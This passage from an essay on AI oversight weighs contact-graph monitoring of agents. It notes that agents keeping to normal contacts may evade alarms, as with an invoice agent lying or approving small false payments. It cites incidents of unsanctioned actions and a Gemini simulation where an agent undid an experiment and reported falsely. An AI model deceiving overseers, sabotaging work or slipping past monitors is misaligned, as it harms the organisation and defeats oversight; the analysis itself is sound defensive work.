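However, an agent that has to stay within its normal contacts to avoid an alarm can't do many of the things that make a rogue agent dangerous. The invoice agent can lie to the clerk, but it can't send the supplier list to a competitor, rent a server or recruit another company's agents. All the real incidents described above involved contacts outside the organisation. Anthropic believes its four cybersecurity incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated from the internet as intended.

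AISI also drew this lesson. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI tightened internet access and began monitoring tests as they run before resuming most of its evaluations.

The reply is strongest for an agent with a few contacts that can each do little damage, but even then the harm can add up. If the invoice agent approved one false payment of $2,000 a week, the company would lose about $100,000 a year without any new edge appearing in the graph. A second person who checked payments against deliveries would reduce the loss. That person would need to look only at the ledger, because the baseline covers the other routes the agent could use to do harm.

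Whether the system blocks an unusual contact or only raises an alarm also matters. AISI stopped its runs within an hour of the alert, but the unsanctioned actions had begun three days earlier. If an agent can send away a database in one message, an alert that someone reads the next morning won't stop it. Software that allows only listed contacts sets a firmer limit. A system with a learned baseline can do the same by holding unusual messages until someone approves them, but every false alarm then delays legitimate work.

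The argument is much weaker for agents with broad normal behaviour, such as a research agent that visits new websites every day. It is also weak when an agent can do a lot of damage through its usual contacts. In the Gemini simulation, the agent needed only its own workspace to undo an experiment, and its false report could have led the team to release a model that lacked the intended change. A coding agent may contact only the company's code repository, but if the company runs that code on thousands of machines, restricting the agent to the repository would do little to limit the damage.
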